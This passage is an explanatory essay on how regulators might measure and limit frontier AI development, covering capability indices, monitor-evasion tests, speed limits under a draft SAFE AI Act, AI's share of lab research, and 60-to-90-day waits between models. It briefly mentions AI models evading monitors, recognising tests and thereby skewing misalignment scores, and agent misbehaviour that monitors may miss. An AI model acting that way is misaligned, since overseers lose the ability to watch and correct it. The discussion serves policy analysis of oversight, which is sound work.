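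Kaplan would instead combine several safeguards. Developers would measure capability after all training, for example with the ECI. They would test directly whether models can evade monitoring, and track how much AI is speeding up research. Outside auditors would work inside the companies, and developers would wait before using a new model to build its successor.

The evasion test comes closest to the purpose of the limit. A model could become much better at evading monitors while its ECI hardly changed. But the test can mislead if models recognise it as a test. Anthropic's automated scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for the larger Fable 5.2. Kaplan cautions that such results are harder to interpret as models become more aware of being tested.

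A decision based on several measures needs a rule for combining them. A regulator could avoid choosing weights by requiring a developer to stop if any one measure crossed its threshold. This rule would catch a danger that an average might hide, but it would also cause more false alarms. If three independent measures each gave a false alarm 5 per cent of the time, at least one would do so about 14 per cent of the time.

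### Limits on the speed of progress

In December 2026, three members of the US House of Representatives put forward a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as one of three serious bills on advanced AI, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

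Blocking models above a capability threshold requires only an ordinal scale, which ranks them, but a speed limit on AI progress requires an interval scale, on which equal differences in score mean equal differences in capability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no interval scale exists for AI capability, because every available measure tracks something related to capability and may distort it.

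The ECI is an obvious candidate because its makers claim that equal steps mean equal progress. Anthropic's version had been rising by about 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6, according to a company statement quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*. But a regulator would struggle to enforce a limit near that rate from one model to the next. Epoch AI gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4, which is about as wide as six months of progress at Anthropic's rate. A regulator might therefore be unable to tell whether a developer had kept to the limit or moved much faster. A developer could also break the limit without having sped up, if newer tests had stretched the top of the scale.

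Using several measures might not resolve a dispute about how fast AI is progressing. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures, so a developer accused of advancing AI too quickly could cite the fourth in its defence.

The choice of models matters as much as the choice of scale. thezvi reports that the estimated speed-up at Anthropic rose from about 1.7 to 1.9 once recent internal models were included. A limit based on public releases would miss such models while they were helping with research. Outsiders would also struggle to check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A regulator would need a legal right to see this evidence.

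Another option is to measure AI's part in the research itself. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the research AI does, how well people oversee its agents, and how companies divide their computing power. According to the company's own figures, reported in Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Claude has led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development since August and taken some part in more than 90 per cent. A limit would have very different effects depending on which share it was based on. Neither share measures how fast the research is going, because the pace could double while Claude still led 26 per cent.

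The figures on oversight are also hard to interpret alone. Anthropic's monitors blocked about one in 47,000 of the agents' decisions. The rate could be low because the agents seldom misbehave or because the monitors miss most misbehaviour. Safety work used 6 per cent of the computing power for research and development in one week of July, but that share doesn't measure how much the work achieved.

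Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that developers might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build more advanced ones, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). A regulator could apply this limit by counting days, without measuring how much better one model is than another, although it would still need a threshold for which models count as powerful. A 90-day wait would limit a developer to about four rounds of self-improvement a year, but it would not limit how large each improvement could be.
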